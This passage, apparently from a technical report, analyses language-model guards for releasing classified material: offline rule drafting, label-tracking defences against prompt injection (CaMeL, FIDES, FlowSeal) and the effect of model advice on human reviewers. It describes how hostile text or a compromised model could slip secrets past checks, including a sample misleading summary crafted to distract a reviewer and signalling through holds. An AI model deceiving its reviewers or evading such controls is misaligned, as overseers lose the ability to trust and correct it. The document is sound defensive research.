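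The form can't carry information that it has no field for. If the next report warns of floating mines near the quay, the agency learns only that the quay is open. Someone has to notice the gap and either extend the form, which needs new approval, or send the warning by another route.

### Rules drafted offline

The last design keeps the model away from live traffic. An agency gives the model the classification guide and some old reports, and it proposes entries for the word list, such as "hydrophone", "acoustic array" and "hear a ship pass". People review the proposals and test them on documents whose correct treatment they know. They sign the approved list and load it into the guard, which applies it as a deterministic filter. The model never reads tonight's report, so an outsider's notice in that report can't influence the model.

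If the model may only add entries to a dirty word list, it can again block a release but not authorise one. The guard still holds every message that it would have held under the shorter list. A compromised model could leave out an important phrase, but the guard would be no weaker than before. It could also propose "the", which would make the guard hold nearly all English prose, but a reviewer would notice that.

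Other kinds of rule can enlarge the set of released items. A model might generate a proposed rule to ignore "wren" in paragraphs about birds, to reduce false holds. An insider could then get a paragraph that names COPPER WREN past this check by adding a sentence about nesting boxes. Exceptions, lists of approved words and new message formats need much closer review than additions.

Conventional software can help the reviewers. If both rules are ordinary regular expressions, a program can determine whether the new one passes anything that the old one held, and can print an example. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. A model translates plain-language requirements into formal logic. A checking program then examines every path that an agent's plan could take and returns one that breaks a rule, if any does. If the model mistranslates a requirement,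 the checker will test the plan against the wrong rule, so people have to read the formal version.

Items face no extra delay at the guard, but the rules are always somewhat out of date. If an operation gets a new code name overnight, the guard won't catch it until people have reviewed the next list. Even then, the guard will catch only the phrases on the list.

### Tracking labels through a model

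Other designs label data and use those labels to determine the label of anything a model produces from it. There are measurements for three of these systems, all built for AI agents.

**CaMeL**, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to use two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in his proposal. If a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in meeting notes, hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can replace the address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and ordinary code checks both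 before every action.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2% on average across five models. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the improvement. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

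These tests used no security policies, so the results measure the separation of the two models and not the label checks. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent correctly treated a hostile passage as data but then put it into its instructions to the next agent, which trusted them. When the researchers made agents send data through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. A chain of guards could have the same problem if one guard's output became part of the next model's instructions.

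**FIDES**, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. If a model reads two texts, only people allowed to read both may read its answer. FIDES policies can require that untrusted text has not influenced the decision to act, a requirement that Costa and colleagues relate to robust declassification.

They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o. With policy checks on, none succeeded, but agents completed fewer tasks, even without attacks.

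| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES restricts where data goes, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times. The website can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the program never sends it. A veto-only model that signals through its holds would use the same kind of channel.

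**FlowSeal** (Shim and colleagues, September 2026) protects private records from people who trick an assistant into revealing them. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message. If the assistant has read protected records and the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the message with the records and labels it SAFE or BLOCKED. In an attack that disguised a request for records as work on a shared document, leakage was 0.5%, compared with 52.2% under an earlier defence. Across all eight attacks, leakage ranged from 0% to 3.3%. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

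Shim and colleagues prove that, in FlowSeal, no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly outputs SAFE, so by the standard of a guard that model authorises releases. Leakage rose to 24.9% when they replaced the model with a rule that passed everything, and the assistant completed no tasks when the rule blocked everything. FlowSeal also had many false holds, with only 32.7% of the records reaching the recipient when the owner was willing to consent. The study did not cover prompt injection, which a guard's designers would have to expect.

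All three systems depend on labels that somebody else supplies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator couldn't know in advance which fields an attack would use. FlowSeal takes its labels from the owner of the records or from existing access lists.

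Help is most useful to a guard when a label is wrong, but a label-tracking system would accept the wrong label on the hurried officer's note. To catch the mistake, it would have to record that the sensor paragraph came from the SECRET report, much as the Norwegian researchers' workspace records imported documents, and keep the SECRET label on the copy. It would then also label the harmless ferry news from the same report SECRET, and someone would have to approve the news for release. Like the workspace, it would miss a secret that the officer typed from memory.

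## Does a human reviewer make the model's errors acceptable?

A human reviewer will stop some of the secrets that a model passes, but an agency can't assume the reviewer will stop most of them. In experiments with trained classifiers, correct advice from software helped participants, but wrong advice sometimes made them miss classified text. A reviewer at a guard would have a harder task than these participants, because forbidden items are rare there and the reviewer may have only seconds for each item.

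### What the rules ask of a reviewer

A U.S. Defense Department requirement, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The ALG that is part of a CDS must enforce the use* (2025), says that a cross-domain solution must enforce human review for the data flows and conditions its owner defines. The system must display the item as the program that created it would, then wait for the reviewer's decision. The reviewer can stop an item alone, but an approved item must still pass any remaining filters.

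Countries differ on whether the approver has to be a person. New Zealand's GCSB defines the "trusted sources" who approve releases as designated personnel, while Australia also accepts approved systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had referred to approved "services" rather than systems. In the September 2026 edition of its rules, it holds only human users accountable for the transfers they perform.

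In the United States, people who move files off a contractor's classified system must sign an authorization form. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) template, *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), has space for three signatures but does not require anyone to state how often the agent makes mistakes. The agent confirms that they attended training and accepts responsibility for following the procedure. A manager agrees to order such transfers only when absolutely necessary, and a security officer certifies that the agent has extensive knowledge of the relevant classification guides.

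At the US Department of Energy, which controls nuclear secrets, derivative classifiers may classify a document or raise its level, but only derivative declassifiers may lower it, according to the department's *Understanding Classification Brochure for DOE HQ*. A veto-only model has a similar one-way power. Under the department's 2014 order *Identifying Classified Information*, officials who misclassify a document face no penalty if they acted within their authority and interpreted the guidance reasonably. The order is older than today's language models, and it is unclear whether accepting a model's advice would count as a reasonable interpretation.

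Some sites require two human reviewers. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, a user moving a text file from the secure network to the open one has to find a classifier from an assigned pool. The classifier copies the file into an area the user can't change, reads it, and gets a second classifier to confirm the decision. Under the laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2022), classifiers may not review their own files, and their authority to review expires unless the laboratory renews it.

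Two-person review isn't universal. According to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, administrators can set the American ISSE guard for single or dual review. Everfox's product page, *Secure Multi-Directional File Transfer for Segmented Networks*, advertises both two-person review and "self-release".

As with a filter and a model, a second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. But Livermore allows the second classifier to read the file on the first one's screen, so the first verdict may influence the second. The two reviews are even less independent if a model does one of them and the human sees its answer. karectl's *Two-Person Review Rule* (2025), which covers the release of research data and not a classified guard, already counts a model as one of the two reviewers. An automatic agent always does the first review, and a human does the second.

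### What advice does to trained classifiers

The most direct evidence on such advice comes from Sandia National Laboratories, another American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments with derivative classifiers, the people who apply existing classification decisions to new documents.

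In the first experiment, 14 participants each read 24 excerpts about one weapon system. Each excerpt was about a paragraph long, and 16 were classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none, so a third of all suggestions were wrong. Some suggestions appeared as the output of a machine-learning model, with a score, a list of key terms and highlighting in the text. Others appeared as the output of a rule-based model, with the rules that applied from the classification guide. When the rule-based model wrongly suggested "unclassified", participants saw no rules or highlighting.

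Participants were better at telling classified from unclassified excerpts when they saw correct suggestions and worse when they saw wrong ones. Accuracy fell most clearly, to 25% below the unaided level, when the machine-learning model labeled a classified excerpt unclassified and displayed its terms and highlighting. Sandia withheld the underlying scores for security reasons, but if unaided participants had caught 80 in 100 classified excerpts, a 25% drop would mean that participants shown these wrong suggestions caught 60. The rule-based model's wrong suggestions, which came without explanations, caused no significant drop.

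Stites and colleagues conclude that classifiers are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the model gives more information with it. That may be right, but the two conditions also used different kinds of model. If the researchers divided the excerpts evenly, each participant saw only two classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion from each model.

The second experiment was more realistic. Seven participants read documents of 1 to 113 pages alongside an interactive classification guide, and only the rule-based model gave advice. Eight documents in the full set had suggestions, two of which were wrong.

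| Suggestion on a classified document | Accuracy compared with no advice | Time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% higher (95% interval: 43% to 157% higher) | 42% shorter |
| Wrong | 14% higher (95% interval: 85% lower to 113% higher) | 10% shorter, with widely overlapping intervals |

The interval for wrong suggestions is too wide to show whether they do harm. The correct and wrong suggestions were also on different documents, which may explain part of the difference between the rows.

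Participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. If reviewers at a guard behave the same way, asking for a second opinion only when a reviewer feels unsure would miss some of the worst errors.

Neither experiment tested rare secrets. Most of the documents were classified, and at least a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so participants had plenty of chances to notice that the model could fail. They also had no previous experience with the models and couldn't consult a colleague, as classifiers normally can.

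People tend to miss things that seldom appear. Stites and colleagues call this the prevalence effect and cite a 2005 study of visual search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Searching a picture and reviewing a report for release both involve long runs of harmless items, but a reviewer must also compare each sentence with the guide, and may read a secret attentively without recognising it. Lai and Tan's 2019 study, which Stites and colleagues also cite, is closer to report review because it concerns text. Software helped people identify deceptive writing, but it was right so consistently that the study provides little evidence about how people recover from its errors.

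### Three corrections in a thousand

Suppose a model passes 1,000 items a day to one reviewer, who should hold three of them. An eight-hour shift without breaks allows 28.8 seconds per item. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read about 115 words in that time, if they don't stop to open the classification guide. On average, the reviewer has one error to correct every 2 hours and 40 minutes, and would be right about 99.7% of the items if they approved everything unread.

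Experience will also discourage the reviewer from holding messages. A reviewer who catches 80% of the forbidden messages and wrongly holds 1% of the others will hold about 2.4 messages a day correctly and 10 wrongly. People waiting for those ten messages may complain, but usually nobody complains about a secret the reviewer missed, because nobody on the high side knows it crossed.

Even an alert reviewer has a reason to pass suspicious items. Suppose a sentence looks odd in a way that is ten times as common in forbidden items as in permitted ones. The odds that the item is forbidden are then

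(3 ÷ 997) × 10 ≈ 0.03

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will pass an item that has about a 3% probability of being one that should be held. But if the guard's owners consider a false release 100 times as bad as a false hold, the reviewer should hold any item for which that probability is above about 1%. The owners have to explain this to reviewers and then tolerate the extra false holds.

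Improving the model may reduce leaks less than its test results suggest. Suppose a new version passes one forbidden item a day instead of three, but the reviewer, who now finds almost nothing, catches 40% of them instead of 80%. The guard still releases an average of 0.6 forbidden items a day.

### Why reviewers still need help

Unaided reviewers aren't a high standard. State Department reviewers misread their own guidance during the cable pilot, and the Sandia results suggest that classification is hard even for trained people. If the 100% improvement in the second experiment compares group averages, unaided participants were right about at most half of the classified documents, since a score above 50% can't double. The scoring was strict, because participants had to name both the level and the category. But a tool that doubles accuracy and cuts the time spent on long documents by 42% would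 be valuable.

A model can also stop forbidden items before they reach the reviewer. Suppose 30 arrive each day and the model stops 27, leaving the reviewer with the three in the workload example. The next table compares ordinary traffic with traffic from an attacker who has found a wording the model always passes. It assumes the reviewer catches the attacker's item as often as any other forbidden item.

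| Who checks the items | Secrets released a day in ordinary traffic | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, catching 80% | 6 | 20% |
| Model, then a reviewer who catches 80% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Model, then a reviewer who catches 40% | 1.8 | 60% |
| Model alone | 3 | 100% |

In ordinary traffic, the model helps even if the reviewer's attention halves, but the same loss of attention triples the attacker's chance of success. An agency that measures only ordinary traffic would see leaked secrets fall from 6 to 1.8 a day and conclude that the guard had become safer.

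### When the model misleads the reviewer

An attacker who controls the model can also work on the reviewer. For the hurried officer's document, which contains the sensor paragraph, the model could write this summary:

> This is a routine port notice. Ferries are running and the north channel is closed to fishing boats. The last paragraph repeats a notice that the harbour master published on 2 March.

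The first two sentences describe the permitted part accurately. The last one is false, but a reviewer with 29 seconds won't look for the notice. The model could also highlight the ferry news to draw the reviewer's attention away from the sensors.

In the first Sandia experiment, the researchers created wrong suggestions by changing the verdict of a correct decision but keeping its term list and highlighting. Participants therefore saw what the model had found in the text alongside the wrong verdict. An attacker could choose much more persuasive material.

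An attacker can influence the reviewer without directly controlling the model. If a quoted notice leads the model to answer "pass", the notice may also affect the reasons the model gives. A reviewer who relies on those reasons lets the attacker's words influence the release, which robust declassification forbids.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

The Sandia experiments did not compare safeguards, so the case for the following ones rests mainly on reasoning.

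**Reviewers can judge before seeing the model's advice**, so that its summary doesn't shape their first verdict. The guard records the reviewer's answer and only then displays the model's. The reviewer might still defer to the model and change a correct "hold" to "pass", so any change from "hold" to "pass" should need a second person's approval. This procedure loses most of the time savings that the advice offers.

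Hiding the verdict achieves little if the reviewer knows that the model has passed everything in the queue. The model's verdict is wrong for every forbidden item in such a queue. The guard could mix in the items that the model held, without marking them. With the 27 held items included, about 3% of the queue would be forbidden instead of 0.3%, and the guard's owners could see how many of the 27 the reviewer caught. Those items would stay held whatever the reviewer decided, unless somebody separately overruled the model.

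A reviewer who sees the source text can find a sentence that the model's summary omits. The Defense Department already requires items to be displayed in their original form. The model could still help by marking passages that might be secret, but it shouldn't offer reasons to release anything. This arrangement works only if the reviewer also has time to read the unmarked passages.

**Seeding test items** means adding documents with invented secrets to the queue. With 20 a day, about 2.3% of the items would be forbidden, and the reviewer would spend less than ten minutes a day reading the test items. After 20 working days, the owners would have 400 results. If the reviewer had caught 80%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Code outside the model must hold back every test item, whatever the reviewer decides. The test items also have to resemble the secrets that the model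 misses, since obvious fakes would overstate the reviewer's catch rate.

**Sampling released items** measures errors in real traffic but finds them slowly. If 0.6 secrets a day get past the reviewer and a colleague rereads 5% of the released items, the colleague will find one about every 33 working days, by which time the guard will have released about 20. Sampling suits an archive better, because the release of old records can be delayed until the sample has been checked.

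Reviewing only a sample of a document has a similar weakness. *Trusted download*, an old American procedure preserved in a 2012 web archive, required a knowledgeable user to review at least 20% of a large printout. A reviewer who read only 20% would have an 80% chance of missing a single secret sentence placed at random.

All these safeguards depend on reviewers having enough time to read. At two minutes per item, 1,000 items take 33 hours, which is more than a day's work for four people. An agency that justifies the model by staff savings may not have enough reviewers to do this.
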